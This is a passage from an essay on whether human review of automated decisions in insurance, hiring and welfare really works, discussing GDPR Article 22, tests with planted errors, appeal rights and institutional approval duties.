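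This could happen with the insurer's one-in-seven handler. Most wrong outputs get past the review, but because the handler sometimes changes a result, the insurer can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. If the insurer is right, customers also lose their right to human intervention, since the legal commentary treats the review as having already taken place. They could then have less protection than if the insurer had openly automated the decision.

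I find this second argument more convincing than the first. People often approve harmful requests, but volunteers caught many more of them when they had better information. Whether reviewers can do the job depends on the information, workload and authority the company gives them, and the company can measure the result.

### Testing the reviewers first

The law could require companies to show that their human oversight works before they use a system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists. Or the company can run a trial in which reviewers monitor the system and researchers count how many errors the reviewers catch and correct.

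A checklist takes few resources, but a company can pass it with reviewers who catch almost no errors. A trial measures how well reviewers catch errors, but it takes expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running a trial when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

A basic trial need not be very large. To show with 90% confidence that its handlers miss no more than 20% of errors, the insurer would need 11 randomly assigned errors with none missed, or 18 with one missed. If it kept errors to 2% of cases, 11 errors would require about 550 cases, or 55 hours of work at six minutes each. A large insurer could manage that once, but it would be harder for a small company that has to repeat the trial after every update or change of staff.

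Trials are less useful where people disagree about what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%. This shortfall is a sign of unfairness, but the reviewer may still decide that the selection was fair, and researchers would struggle to say whether the reviewer had missed an error.

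### Appeals and duties on institutions

The law can also give people a right of appeal, as the GDPR and UK law do. An appeal can introduce new evidence and correct an error that the first reviewer approved. But many people never appeal, as in Michigan, and a successful appeal may change only one case, as under Robodebt. A right of appeal therefore works best when the company has to explain each refusal and investigate any rule whose decisions are repeatedly reversed.

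Green proposes placing the main duty on the institution. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This would make the agency responsible for the design instead of blaming a caseworker for missing an error. SB 1120 imposes a weaker duty of this kind by requiring insurers to review their tools' performance periodically.

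Institutions can fail, as Australia's did with Robodebt, and an agency that wants the savings may produce weak evidence. Outside approval guards against this better than self-assessment. Before allowing a private insurer to deny claims automatically, a regulator could ask for the results of tests with planted errors and of random audits. The approval should lapse when the insurer replaces the model or sharply increases its claims handlers' caseload, because the evidence would no longer apply to the system in use.
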